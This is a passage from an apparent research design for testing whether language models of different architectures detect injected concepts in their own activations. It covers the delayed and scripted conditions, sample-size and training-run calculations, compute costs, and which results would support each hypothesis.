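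The experiment would therefore have an immediate condition, a delayed condition in which the model writes about 1,000 tokens of its own, and a scripted condition with a passage of 1,024 tokens. In the delayed condition, a copy of the model that received no injection should read the same conversation and guess whether there was an injection. Detection counts as introspective only to the extent that the injected model does better than this copy.

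Changing where and when the injection is made helps explain why the recurrent model fails in the scripted condition. If the model misses an injection into the residual stream but detects one made directly in its state at the same moment, it can keep and read the injected information, so it probably failed to store the first injection. If it misses both but detects a state injection made just before the question, the information probably faded before the question was asked.

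### How many trials

Suppose one model detects 10% of injections and another 20%. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of injected trials each model needs is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01
  = 196
```

About 200 trials per model are therefore enough if false positives are close to zero. If both models gave false positives on 10% of clean trials, and one detected 20% of injections and the other 30%, the clean trials would add noise, and each model would need about 430 injected and 430 clean trials.

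Testing whether delay harms one architecture more than another takes more data. Suppose a transformer detects 30% of injections both immediately and after a delay, while a recurrent model falls from 30% to 20%. This comparison involves four rates, each with its own error:

```
n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 620
```

The trials must also be independent, but repeated trials on the same concept are correlated. Gemma detected some concepts nearly every time and others never. If repeated answers on the same concept have a correlation of 0.5, ten trials on it give only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones. The experiment should therefore use about 650 different concepts, each once per condition. Each concept needs a residual-stream injection, a memory injection and a clean trial at each of three timings, which makes 5,850 trials per model. The looped models need more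 because they have additional injection sites.

### Why trials cannot replace training runs

Running more trials gives a more precise score for one trained model, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the same architecture were trained with different random starting weights or a different order of training text. Allen-Zhu found that these differences can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Detection could vary more, since models aren't ordinarily trained for it.

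If `σ` is the spread between training runs, `e` is the sampling error in each run's score and `R` is the number of runs per architecture, the standard error of the difference between two architectures is:

```
SE = √(2 × (σ² + e²) / R)
```

More trials reduce only `e`. Suppose `σ` is 5 points and each architecture has one run. Even with unlimited trials, the standard error would be 7.1 points, and two runs of the same architecture would differ by 10 points or more about 16% of the time. With six runs per architecture and 650 concepts, the standard error falls to about 3 points, which gives roughly an 85% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. The 5-point value is a guess, so the experimenter should update it after the first few runs.

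Training four architectures six times each gives 24 models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and counting each looped model as four ordinary ones, this would take about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or about 1.4 times the computation used to train Olmo Hybrid 7B. Training the Olmo pair six times would take far more. Researchers can instead repeat just the pair's DPO stage, with the preference pairs in a different order each time, but this measures only the variation from post-training, so the results would describe those two pretrained models and not hybrids in general.

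### Results that would favour each position

The main score is the rate at which the model detects an injection into the residual stream, minus its false-positive rate. The experimenter should fix this score, the two timings to compare (immediate and scripted) and the 10-point threshold before seeing any results.

The results would support **looping helps** if the looped models beat the ordinary transformers by a clear margin in the immediate condition when the injection is in the second loop, with two loops remaining. An advantage only for injections in the last loop would resemble what Chen and colleagues found for naming in Ouro, and would not support this position. Because looped models use more computation, a positive result would need to be followed by a comparison with transformers that have four times as many layers.

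The results would indicate that **compression hurts** if the transformers and recurrent models score about the same in the immediate condition, but the recurrent models lose clearly more in the scripted one. The hybrids should lose little, and the recurrent models should still remember a visible word and its meaning over the same delay.

The claim that architecture hardly matters needs evidence that the differences are small. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment could also fail to find one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen limit. With six runs per architecture and a limit of 10 points, the observed difference would have to be below about 4.5 points to pass. This should hold in both the immediate and scripted conditions.

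If all the models score near zero, the experimenter can't draw any of these conclusions and should run the two checks suggested earlier, a probe just before the answer and a copy of each model fine-tuned to report injections. If both checks succeed in every architecture, the experimenter should change the post-training next.
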